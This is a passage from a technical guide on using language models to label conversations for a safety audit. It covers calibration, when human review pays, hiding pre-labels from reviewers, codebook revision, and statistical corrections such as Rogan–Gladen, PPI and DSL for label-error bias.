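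In the example from the audit, the safety team's model is right on 80% of the 2,000 labels where it has low confidence and 97.9% of the other 18,000, where it has high confidence. If its confidence is 70% for the first group and 99% for the second, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 points and 1.1 points. Weighting each gap by the group's share of the labels gives a calibration error of 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.011, or about 0.02.

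*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites research in which stated confidence was often poorly calibrated, and usually worse than token probabilities in models trained with reinforcement learning. The newest models did better in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), which measured stated confidence for 19 LLMs on 15 labelling tasks. The median calibration error was 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 5. Jev, a model designed to return a probability for each category, scored 0.157, and the other 16 LLMs had larger errors than Jev.

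An average gap of 6.6 percentage points is still larger than the safety team's overall error rate of 3.85%, so the team shouldn't treat the stated number as the chance that a label is right. It can use the number to sort conversations into groups and then measure each group's error rate, as in the stratified audit.

A well-calibrated score can still be useless for choosing what to review. If 96.15% of a model's labels were correct and it reported 96.15% confidence in every one, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the team couldn't use its scores to decide which conversations to read first.

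Even a calibrated score that separates the groups well leaves many errors among the confident labels. These 18,000 labels are 97.9% accurate, but there are so many of them that they include 370 of the 770 errors. A team that reviewed only doubtful labels would miss those 370 errors.

Some confident errors come with no warning signs. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites evidence that models can depart from a codebook's definitions while producing plausible labels. If the model applies the everyday sense of "harmful" instead of the codebook's, or if the codebook omits dangerous dieting advice, the model can give the wrong label with high confidence, repeat it in every run and match a second model given the same instructions. A verifier trained on labels from people who used that codebook would also accept that label. The best protection is to have someone who knows the subject check a random sample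 of confident labels.

### When a review is worth its cost

Sending a label to a person is worthwhile when

error probability × detection rate × cost of the error > cost of review

Suppose one reading costs $1 (two minutes at $30 an hour) and the reviewer catches half of the errors. The table shows how much an error must cost before a review pays for itself, with the 20,000 conversations grouped once by the model's confidence and once by its label.

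| Group | Conversations | Errors | Chance that a label is wrong | Review pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 2,000 | 400 | 20% | $10 |
| High confidence | 18,000 | 370 | 2.1% | $97 |
| Flagged as harmful | 1,370 | 570 | 42% | $5 |
| Not flagged | 18,630 | 200 | 1.1% | $186 |

If every error costs $20, the team should review only the low-confidence labels. At $100, the rule favors reviewing everything, but it doesn't account for correct labels that a reviewer changes to wrong ones. A reviewer who does this to 1% of correct labels would fix 185 errors among the high-confidence conversations and create 176, spending 600 hours to remove nine errors. Among the low-confidence conversations, the same reviewer would fix 200 errors and create 16 in 67 hours. The team therefore has to subtract the expected cost of the new errors from the left side of the rule.

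This matters most when the two kinds of error have very different costs. Suppose missing a harmful conversation costs $500 and a false flag costs $5. Reviewing an unflagged conversation then saves an average of $2.68 before the cost of reading, even though only 1.1% of those labels are wrong. Reviewing a flagged conversation saves an average of $1.04 by removing false flags, but loses an average of $2.92 if the reviewer wrongly clears 1% of the true flags. The team would do better to leave the flags alone than to have one person clear them, even though 42% are wrong. It could also require two people to agree before clearing a flag.

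The detection rate also varies between items. People caught 31% of the emissions errors that required knowing the rules. At that rate, reviewing a low-confidence label pays only if an error costs more than $16. When informed readers are evenly split on a conversation, one more reader can't be said to detect an error, and someone has to decide how the codebook should treat the case.

Routing by category can work better than routing by confidence. In Liu and colleagues' study of teachers' messages, for 15 of the 72 codes, the expert preferred the human coders' use of the code two to five times as often as the models'. For 12 others, the expert consistently preferred the models' use. With so many codes, some of these differences are probably due to chance, but a team that confirmed the pattern on new messages could send people every label in the first group and few in the second.

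### Whether the checker should see the label

Routing sends reviewers the conversations with low-confidence pre-labels, which are the least reliable. One in five of these pre-labels is wrong, compared with one in 26 across the whole collection.

Wang, Kim and colleagues tested how seeing an LLM's label affects human accuracy. Participants labelled items with no help, with the LLM's label, or with its label and an explanation. On SNLI, a dataset in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another, they were most accurate with both the label and the explanation. On a second task, judging the stance of a text, accuracy did not differ significantly. These averages combine opposite effects, because more assistance made people more accurate when the LLM was right, but seeing its label made them less accurate when it was wrong. In those cases, adding the explanation made no difference.

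The models have changed since 2024, but the problem comes from the design, because a good verifier selects for human review the items whose pre-labels are most likely to mislead. The safety team should hide the pre-labels on these conversations, at least until the annotators have recorded their own answers.

#### Models that check labels

A model can also check labels. Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI Annotation Orchestration*, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Sonnet label what tutors were doing in 30 online maths sessions, such as giving a hint or praising the student. Each model then checked its own labels or another model's against the codebook, and kept or revised them. Average kappa with the reference labels was 0.32 before checking, 0.64 after models checked their own labels and 0.44 after they checked each other's.

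These gains are large, but the reference labels are a weak basis for measuring them. One researcher and Gemini each labelled all 1,881 utterances, and the labels they agreed on became the reference. An outside reviewer settled the 501 disagreements without knowing which label came from the model, and chose Gemini's label in 53% of them. Gemini's first set of labels therefore matches about 88% of the reference. In the experiment, however, agreement before checking rarely exceeded moderate levels for any model, including Gemini. The study doesn't explain why Gemini did so much worse the second time, and some of the apparent gain may come from an unusually poor starting point.

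The published figures also conflict. After self-checking, Gemini averaged 0.77, GPT-5 0.73 and Claude more than 0.60, which would make the overall average at least 0.70, not the reported 0.64. In one passage, Claude lowered agreement when it checked GPT-5's labels; in another, it consistently raised agreement on some categories. A second pass against the codebook probably helps, but a team should measure the gain on its own data.

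A checking model may also be swayed by the label in front of it. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, studied systems that decide whether two database entries refer to the same thing. *The Fast and the Furious*, for instance, is the name of both a film and a franchise. Three LLMs saw each system's decision and scored from 0 to 10 how well the evidence justified it. They scored correct decisions above incorrect ones between 12% and 87% of the time, depending on the model, data and prompt, while guessing would do so 50% of the time. Telling the LLMs to reason through the evidence in eight steps didn't solve the problem.

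The LLMs did far better when they predicted whether the entries matched without seeing the decision. On biomedical terms, they gave true matches a higher score than non-matches 93% to 95% of the time. In another test, Ravideshik and Kejriwal reversed only the displayed decision. The score changed by more than two points in 53% to 99% of pairs, and the strongest model's scores changed the most.

They note that reversing the decision shows that it affects the score, but doesn't establish that the judges were biased towards whatever decision they saw. A good judge should also change its score when a correct decision becomes an incorrect one, and the direction of the changes was mixed. The judges did better when no decision was visible, but this doesn't establish bias either, because that prompt also changed the task from judging a decision to making one.

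The safety team can avoid the possible influence without settling the question of cause. A second model can label each conversation from scratch, and a program can compare the two labels. This costs about the same as asking the second model whether the first label is right.

### From a disputed label to a better codebook

Adjudication should begin with independent coding. Two annotators could label the 2,000 doubtful conversations, and a third person could read those on which they differ, with both labels visible. The software can hide who assigned each label and shuffle the order of the labels. Ahtisham and colleagues did this by calling the two sources "Rater 1" and "Rater 2" and switching them at random. Their reviewer had to choose one of the two labels, but an adjudicator should also be able to reject both or decide that the codebook does not settle the case.

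The adjudicator then records a reason, such as "annotator missed the passage about dosage", "user's age unknown" or "no rule on dieting". Without a reason, the team gets a corrected label but doesn't learn which of the four sources of doubt was responsible. Written reasons also help adjudicators stay consistent. Lyberg reports that coders given the same material twice sometimes changed more than 10% of their codes.

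If several reasons point to the same gap, the team should change the codebook. A new rule should state the boundary and include a disputed conversation on each side of it. For the TED talks, one sentence saying whether implied evaluations count would have spared each student from deciding alone. Sometimes merging categories is better than defining the line between them. In the 1970 Swedish census, people's descriptions of their jobs were often too vague for the detailed list of occupations, so the 1975 census combined chemists with physicists, and tailors with dressmakers. The error rate for occupation fell from 13.5% to almost 8%, though coders also had fewer variables to handle in 1975. The drawback was that nobody could count chemists separately any more.

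When the team adds a rule, it should relabel every conversation the rule could affect, including those that nobody disputed. If it adds a rule on dieting and relabels only the disputed conversations, most of the 250 dangerous ones will stay marked as harmless, because the model and the annotators had agreed on them. The model should relabel all 20,000 under the new codebook, which costs little. Human labels also need updating, but annotators can concentrate on the relevant conversations. If a search for food, weight and fasting finds 900 conversations, reading them takes 30 hours, compared with 667 for the whole collection. Each label should record the codebook version used, so that the team can tell old labels from new ones. *CALICO* supports this by keeping versions of the prompts that apply a codebook.

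Some disputes will remain after the rules are clear. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the satellite study, distinguishes tasks that aim to find the true label from tasks where disagreement between people is part of the result. For the second kind, the adjudicator should record the disagreement instead of choosing one label. When the data must contain one label per item, keeping the annotator's first label by default, as in *WhoSaidIt*, is a workable compromise.

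### A category for "unclear"

When the information needed to choose a label is missing, forcing a choice produces a label that looks as reliable as any other. Lyberg argues for "non-specified" categories, and thinks using them more would have avoided many of the errors in the 1970 census. Every major group of occupations and industries had such categories, but administrators feared they would grow too large, so coders often had to guess.

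The administrators had a point, because if coders use the category whenever they are in doubt, the tables lose much of their value, just as they would if people hadn't answered the question. Beck raises a similar concern about "don't know" options. These spare annotators from choosing an unsuitable label but may also encourage them to avoid hard decisions, and Beck concludes that their value is still uncertain.

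"Unclear" can also mean different things to different annotators. Imamovic and colleagues let their annotators mark a sentence as "Ambiguous" if they couldn't tell which category applied, and as "Uncertain" if they weren't confident in their choice. They gave the LLMs an "Ambiguous" option too, and found no overlap between the sentences that the annotators and the LLMs classified as ambiguous. A team that relied on the LLMs' "Ambiguous" labels to find boundary cases would have sent people the wrong sentences. Requiring a reason, with separate options for missing information and a missing rule, is more useful because a person can then check whether the reason is true.

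In 1975, Swedish coders used the non-specified categories more freely, and the statistical office limited the loss by collecting complete information on a sample of the vague cases to estimate how they should be distributed. The safety team could do the same. Suppose it marks 900 of 20,000 conversations as harmful and 400 as unclear. The share of harmful conversations could then be anywhere from 4.5% to 6.5%. If the team obtains the missing context for a random 100 of the 400 unclear conversations and finds that 25 are harmful, it can estimate that about 100 of the 400 are harmful, for a total of 1,000, or 5%. The team can leave the other 300 marked as unclear instead of guessing.

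## What label errors do to results at scale, and how to correct them

The safety team will use most of its labels only in aggregate, to publish the share of harmful conversations, follow a trend or compare languages. The data will usually still contain hundreds of wrong labels, which will affect these results unless the errors cancel out.

### Why more items don't remove the error

The model in the running example flags 6.85% of conversations, while the true share of harmful ones is 5%. If the 20,000 conversations are a random sample of a larger stream, the usual 95% interval around the model's figure runs from 6.5% to 7.2%. With two million conversations, it would run from 6.8% to 6.9%. The true value is outside both intervals, and the larger sample only makes the wrong estimate look more certain. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud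 and colleagues, 2025) borrows the phrase "precisely inaccurate" for this problem.

The interval reflects only the luck of which conversations entered the sample. It ignores the imbalance between false flags and misses, which is the same at any sample size:

share flagged = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

In the running example, the model flags 6.85% of conversations (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.03 × 0.95 = 0.0685). It would flag 3% even if none were harmful. The model overcounts when prevalence is below 13% and undercounts above that, because false flags and misses are equally common at 13%.

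A random sample of about 140 correctly labelled conversations has a standard error of 1.85 percentage points, which is as large as the model's error. A larger human-labelled sample gives a better estimate on average than the model does, however many conversations the model labels.

Label errors also distort trends. Suppose the true share of harmful conversations halves, from 5% to 2.5%. The model's figure falls only from 6.85% to 4.9%, or by 28%. As long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the model's figure moves in the right direction, but by only 77% of the true change in percentage points (0.80 + 0.97 − 1).

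### How errors create or hide a difference

The direction of a measured difference between groups can also be wrong if the model makes different errors in each group. In the audit example, the model found 40 of the 100 harmful conversations in Hindi and 760 of the 900 in other languages. If the true share of harmful conversations is 5% in both groups and the model's specificity is 97% in both, it flags 4.9% of the Hindi conversations and 7.1% of the others. A standard significance test comparing the flagged shares would give a p-value of about 0.0002, even though the true shares are equal.

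The same errors can hide a real difference. If 11% of the Hindi conversations were harmful, the model would flag 7.1% of all Hindi conversations, the same rate as in other languages. The team would report no difference even though harmful advice was more than twice as common in Hindi.

Overall accuracy is a poor indicator of how label errors will affect results. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient records in which a new antibiotic raised the odds of a side effect, with a true logistic regression coefficient of 1.0. Three simulated annotators then labelled which records mentioned the side effect.

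| Errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a random 15% of labels | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects with the new drug and 1% with the old one | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects with the new drug and 30% with the old one | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate of the three annotators produced the estimate of the drug's safety that was closest to the truth. The other two were almost equally accurate, but one made the drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look much more dangerous.

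Yang and Wang also replaced the human labels in two published studies with labels from eight open models. The first study tested a reading programme for young children and estimated an effect of 0.44 from human graders' essay scores. Every model's scores also showed a benefit, but a smaller one, ranging from 0.19 to 0.35. The scores from gpt-oss-120B correlated best with the human scores, but its estimate wasn't the closest to 0.44. The second study had found that Russian state television was more likely to connect officials with good economic news than with bad, but labels from two of the eight models reversed that result.

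The lowest essay estimate came from a seven-billion-parameter model, so part of the spread is due to weak models that a careful team would not choose. The crowd workers who labeled the data in the Russian study may also have made mistakes. But the models can't all be right when they give opposite directions for the same effect, and a researcher who used only one of them would have had no sign that its result might be wrong.

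### How often model labels lead to wrong conclusions

*Large Language Model Hacking* measured this on a much larger scale in 2025, using 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 social science tasks to test 2,361 hypotheses. Each hypothesis was that a label is more common in one group of texts than in another, for example that British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, the researchers ran one regression with the human labels and others with the models' labels.

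A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference where the human labels didn't, missed one that the human labels showed, or showed one in the opposite direction. GPT-4o was the best model tested. Its labels showed a difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. The published error rate of 31% is the average of 26% and 36%, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. The smallest models had error rates of about 50%, hardly better than the 53% for labels assigned at random.

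Even when a model's labels led to the right conclusion, the size of the effect was usually off. Only 2.7% of the effects that GPT-4o correctly identified were within 10% of the size in the human-labelled data.

"Hacking" refers to p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. By choosing among all 18 models and a handful of prompts, the researchers could produce a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered this to 70%. A team can guard against this by fixing the model and prompt before testing anything, and by reporting every combination it tried.

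#### Objections to the 31%

Dallas Card's reply, *Language Model Hacking*, accepts that results vary widely with the choice of model but questions how the study counts errors. The study treats the human labels as correct, but some of the differences that models "missed" may have been flukes in the human data. Card also points out that almost any two groups of texts differ slightly, so "no difference" often means only that the difference in the human labels didn't quite reach statistical significance. The study's results support this concern, since the rate of false differences rose to almost 70% where the human result was close to the significance threshold. A small change in the labels can move such a result across the threshold without changing the estimate much.

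About half of the hypotheses came from splits that the researchers generated themselves, such as whether a text contained a certain word. Card doubts that these resemble questions a social scientist would ask. The word may also influence the model's label directly, so the way the groups were split could itself make errors differ between them. Card would have liked to see more of the random splits, where any significant difference beyond the expected 5% must be an error.

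These objections make 31% a poor estimate of how many published findings are wrong, but the problem remains. Randomly assigned labels produced false differences only 8% of the time, so random noise can't explain the 26% rate for GPT-4o's labels. Some of those differences may be real ones that the human labels narrowly missed, and the rest must come from errors that vary between groups.

The study also reports that agreement between human annotators didn't predict the risk of a wrong conclusion. That result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers had removed items on which annotators disagreed. This gave many tasks a perfect alpha of 1, which left little variation in agreement to test.

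All 18 models are now old, and more accurate ones should lead to fewer wrong conclusions, but the improvement may be slow. The risk of a wrong conclusion was 37% for Llama models with 8 billion parameters and still 32% for those with 70 billion. On one task, the risk was 50% despite an F1 of 0.93.

### Models that fall back on one label

Errors are especially one-sided when a model assigns the same label whenever it is unsure. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label more than 58,000 Bengali social media comments by topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm. The instructions told the models to choose "Other", "Neutral" or "No" in unclear cases. People then labelled 500 of the comments under the same instructions.

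| Label | People | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 46 | 26 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Sarcastic | 35 | 33 | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| Negative sentiment | 90 | 231 | 23 | 29 | 19 |
| Neutral sentiment | 316 | 173 | 446 | 460 | 470 |

Pramanik and colleagues report that the four models missed, on average, 80% of the hateful comments and 75% of the sarcastic ones. Some figures in the paper conflict, but the counts in the table are enough to establish a severe problem. A model can't find more hateful or sarcastic comments than it flags, so on average the models must have missed at least 70% of the hateful comments and 61% of the sarcastic ones.

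The models agreed with each other on nearly all the sarcasm labels because they nearly always answered "No", but Fleiss' kappa was about zero.

Claude is a partial exception because its count of sarcastic comments almost matches the human count, though they may not be the same comments. But it labeled 46% of the comments negative, while people labeled 18% negative and the other models 4% to 6%. Someone studying the mood of Bengali social media would get very different results depending on the model.

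Pramanik and colleagues blame the instructions for the collapse. This is plausible, but they didn't run the models without the fallback rule, and the people who followed the same rule used the fallback labels much less. The models may instead understand Bengali hate speech and sarcasm poorly. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) also found bias and unstable judgements in 17 models tested on Bengali hate speech, and larger models weren't reliably better. A separate "unclear" label would help to distinguish the two explanations, because models could use it for uncertain comments instead of labelling them harmless.

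### Correcting a total with known error rates

If the team knows the model's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards from the share flagged to the true share. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLMs that grade other models' answers. Solving the equation for the share flagged gives

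prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the running example, this is (0.0685 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0385 / 0.77 = 0.05. The numerator subtracts the 3% that the model would flag if every conversation were harmless. Dividing by 0.77 is necessary because the flagged share rises by only 0.77 percentage points for each percentage point of conversations that are actually harmful.

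In practice, the team must estimate the error rates from human labels, and small errors in the specificity estimate matter a great deal when the category is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to correct a classifier that decided whether items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The specificity estimate came from 94 dissimilar pairs, of which the classifier got 91 right. The observed false-positive rate is 3.2%, but with only three errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. If the classifier marked 9% of the pairs as similar, the corrected share could be almost anywhere from zero to 9%. The paper's confidence intervals account for this uncertainty.

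*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when the model is weak. If sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, the formula divides by a number close to zero. The formula also has nothing to correct if the model flags nothing, which happened in one batch described in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of LLM judges that check customer transactions handled by AI agents. The study concludes that a flag rate near zero from such a judge gives almost no information about how common the problem is.

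With the Rogan–Gladen formula, a team can reuse the model's error rates when prevalence changes. If the true share of harmful conversations falls to 2.5% next month, the model will flag 4.9%, and the formula will return 2.5%. But this only works if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If specificity falls from 97% to 96%, the formula will return 3.8%, and the team will miss about half of the improvement.

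### Correcting a total with a random sample

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), introduced in 2023, doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample, and the team calculates how much the model's rate differs from the human rate in that sample. It then subtracts the difference from the model's rate in the whole collection:

estimate = model's rate overall − (model's rate in the sample − human rate in the sample)

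Suppose people independently code 500 of the 20,000 conversations and find 25 harmful ones (5%), while the model flagged 34 of the same 500 (6.8%). The model's rate in this sample is 1.8 percentage points higher, so subtracting 1.8 points from its 6.85% rate across all 20,000 conversations gives a corrected estimate of 5.05%.

The human sample alone would have given 5%, so the reason to use the model is to improve precision. Human labels have a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 per conversation, so the standard error with 500 labels is the square root of 0.0475/500, or 0.97 percentage points. The standard error of PPI depends instead on how much the difference between the human and model labels varies. The labels differ on 3.85% of conversations and the average difference is 1.85 points, so the variance is 0.0385 − 0.0185² = 0.0382. This gives a standard error of 0.87 points, which a team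 could also achieve with about 620 human labels and no model.

#### Giving the model's labels the right weight

An unlucky sample shows why the simple correction isn't the best one. Suppose the random 500 include 40 flagged conversations instead of the expected 34, and annotators find 28 harmful conversations among the 500, or 5.6%. Flagged conversations are overrepresented, so 5.6% is probably too high. The simple correction subtracts the whole excess of 1.15 points (8% minus 6.85%) and gives 4.45%, which is too low.

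Subtracting the full 1.15 points overshoots. Of the flagged conversations, 58.4% are harmful, compared with 1.1% of the unflagged ones, so each extra flag adds only about 0.57 harmful conversations to the sample. Subtracting 0.57 × 1.15 points instead gives 4.9%, much closer to the true rate.

A tuned version of PPI, often called PPI++, uses such a weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the model's labels are badly biased, so the weight affects only precision. With the best weight, the variance is 0.0475 × (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the model's labels and the human ones. In the running example, r is 0.664, so the standard error falls to 0.73 points, the same as with about 895 human labels alone. Using the model therefore saves the team nearly 400 readings, or 13 hours of work.

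Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that for yes-or-no labels and large random samples, no other standard method improves on the optimally weighted one. They also proved that simple PPI is always more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula when both use the same human sample and the model makes any errors. With 500 labels, Rogan–Gladen has a standard error of 1.10 points in the running example, which is larger than the standard error from using the human labels alone.

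Teams can also keep the model's probabilities instead of only its labels. If the model gives one conversation a 51% probability of being harmful and another 99%, both get the label "harmful". *Beyond Hard Labels* finds that keeping the full probabilities affects how precise the corrected estimates are.

### Correcting comparisons and regressions

Subtracting one average difference from every group would leave the false gap between Hindi and the other languages in place. Design-based supervised learning (DSL), also from 2023, corrects the data before the analysis instead of correcting the final figure. It replaces each label with a corrected value:

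corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection

A small statistical model makes the prediction from the LLM's label and other known facts, such as the language. For conversations that nobody coded, the prediction stays unchanged. The team trains the statistical model on one part of the data and applies it to another, so that the prediction isn't fitted to the label it will be compared with.

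Suppose the prediction for a flagged conversation is 0.58, and people coded a random 500 of the 20,000 conversations, so each had a 1 in 40 chance of selection. If the person called the conversation harmful, the corrected value is 0.58 + 40 × 0.42 = 17.4. If the person called it harmless, it is 0.58 − 40 × 0.58 = −22.6. These values make no sense for a single conversation, but each coded conversation represents 40. The corrections therefore cancel the prediction errors when averaged over the collection, even if the predictions are poor. The team can then run its regression or comparison on the corrected values.

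DSL lets the team choose which conversations people read, as long as every conversation has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Coding 250 flagged and 250 unflagged conversations and weighting them correctly gives a standard error of 0.64 points for the overall share, compared with 0.73 for the best method with a simple random sample.

The choice of sample matters even more for comparisons. A random sample of 500 conversations would include only about 50 in Hindi. If 11% of Hindi conversations and 5% of the others were really harmful, human labels from that sample would show a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. Sampling 250 conversations from each group would raise that to about 70%.

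Confidence-driven inference, as *Large Language Model Hacking* describes it, uses a verifier to predict the LLM's errors. Items with a higher predicted error are more likely to be selected for human labeling, but a tenth of the selection is spread evenly so that every item has some chance. The method then uses those chances to weight the human labels and tunes how much it relies on the LLM.

### When the corrections help little

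The gain depends on the model. The table compares the safety team's model with a weaker one that finds 20% of harmful conversations, roughly the rate that Pramanik and colleagues report for hateful comments. Specificity is 97% for both, prevalence is 5%, and people code 500 randomly chosen conversations.

| Method | Standard error, sensitivity 80% | Standard error, sensitivity 20% |
|---|---|---|
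| Human labels alone | 0.97 points | 0.97 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.10 | 5.0 |
| Simple PPI | 0.87 | 1.17 |
| Optimally weighted PPI | 0.73 | 0.96 |

With the weak model, simple PPI is worse than human labels alone, and even the best weight saves only about 19 readings. Simple PPI helps only if the best weight is above one half. For the safety team's model the best weight is 0.57, so simple PPI gains little even there.

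Real tasks can be closer to the second column. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predict which of two chatbot answers a user had preferred. Sensitivity and specificity added up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is guessing and 2 is perfect. With human labels for a random 10% of the comparisons, the 90% intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 with the weighted method. But by the usual formula, the 40 to 50 human labels in each test would alone give an interval of about 24 to 26 points, so even the best correction was no improvement on using those labels alone. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) also found only a marginal gain from PPI++ on human preferences, with 100 to 500 human labels. The paper got better results by first working out which comparisons the LLM tends to judge as people do.

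In practice, the team also has to estimate the best weight from the same few human labels. *No Free Lunch* (2025) warns against adding every available set of model labels on the assumption that a correction makes them harmless.

Results for regressions are mixed. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues compared DSL, PPI and expert labels alone on four datasets, using labels from four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They measured how close each method came to the coefficients that expert labels for the whole dataset would give. DSL came closest on average, and PPI also beat expert labels alone. But both corrections became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. On the misinformation dataset, DSL did worse than expert labels alone at every sample size, and the researchers couldn't find the reason.

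*Large Language Model Hacking* reports less favourable results for the corrections. Mixing human and model labels without correction gave false differences 30% to 38% of the time. With 100 human labels, confidence-driven inference cut this rate to the intended 5%, and using the human labels alone cut it to about 10%. However, the corrections missed real differences far more often than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%.

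DSL misses more real differences than the uncorrected mixture partly because the mixture's intervals are too narrow, which leads it to find more real differences but also more that don't exist. DSL also did slightly worse than the human labels it used, which is harder to explain. Card finds this surprising because the correction should usually help in theory, and suspects that a few cases may distort the average. Card also cites work by Yang and others in which DSL needed about 800 to 1,000 human labels in most studies before it helped. Until someone explains these results, a team with a few hundred labels should calculate its answer both with the correction and from the human labels alone. If the corrected interval isn't narrower than the one from human labels alone, the model's labels haven't added anything to that result.

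### The human labels have to be right

All of these methods move the result towards the human labels. If annotators follow the codebook that omits dangerous dieting advice, and so miss 250 harmful conversations, the corrected share will settle at 3.75%. If they see the pre-labels and miss half of the model's errors, it will settle at 5.9%, which leaves half of the original bias.

Random human mistakes do even more damage when the category is rare. The annotator from the earlier examples mislabels a random 4% of conversations, close to the model's error rate of 3.85%. That makes 760 of the 19,000 harmless conversations false positives, while only 40 of the 1,000 harmful ones are missed, so this annotator would call 8.6% of the collection harmful. A correction based on those labels would move the estimate from 6.85% to 8.6%, away from the true 5%, and the interval would not reflect this error.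 Adding a second independent coder and an adjudicator for the 500 conversations would therefore improve the estimate more than another 500 labels from the same person.

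## Which parts of labelling people should keep

A team can keep a person in the work because that person labels some items more accurately than the model, or because someone needs the authority to overturn a label and answer for it. Having that authority doesn't make a reviewer accurate. Suppose one reviewer has the final say over all 20,000 pre-labels in the running example, corrects half of the model's 770 errors and changes 3% of its correct labels. The finished data contain 962 errors, more than the model made, because 3% is above the break-even rate of 2%.

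### When people make a good model worse

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI system did alone, and the two did together. To compare tasks with different scoring, it used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

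Combining people with AI looks less promising for labelling than for creating content. When people had to choose from a fixed set of options, as they do in labelling, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27. When they created content, it did better by 0.19, although that gain could be chance. The result depended even more on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat the better performer by 0.46 when that was people and fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI.

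Three of the experiments used the same interface and participant pool, and an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. This fits the emissions experiment, in which reviewers missed most of the errors that required knowing the rules.

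Most of those AI systems were not generative, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022–23 alone showed no overall effect. But the loss persists with newer models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison for generative AI with 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than the better of the two working alone.

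AI agents found and read the papers for *AutoAnalysis* and extracted the figures, while the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, built on a different model family, largely agreed with the first. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement doesn't establish accuracy, because different models can make the same mistakes. Human-extracted data gave a similar result in 2024, so the general pattern is more credible than the exact size of the loss.

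Part of the loss may come from how researchers ran the experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study gave people about 30 items in one session, with no practice, and never told them the right answers. Only ten studies had any condition with such feedback. When people got both feedback and the AI's explanations, they and the AI together tended to do better than either alone.

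| Experiments | Combination compared with the better performer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All, 2020–23 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Generative AI, 2026 analysis | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

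No study directly compared people with and without feedback, so something else about those experiments could explain the difference. Feedback is still easy to try in labelling, because a team can show reviewers the adjudicated answers to items they have already judged.

In the 2026 data, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, although this is also only a correlation. Pooling separate judgements also works. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone, because their errors differed. Pooling resembles independent coding followed by adjudication more than a person reading the model's label and accepting it.

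A model that is more accurate than its reviewers is therefore a warning sign, but not proof, that review will do harm. The American verifiers missed many wrong codes but still improved the data because they almost never changed a correct one. A team can measure its own reviewers' detection and overcorrection rates on items with known answers, which is better evidence than an average over other tasks, such as those involving hotel reviews and birds.

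### Definitions and boundary cases

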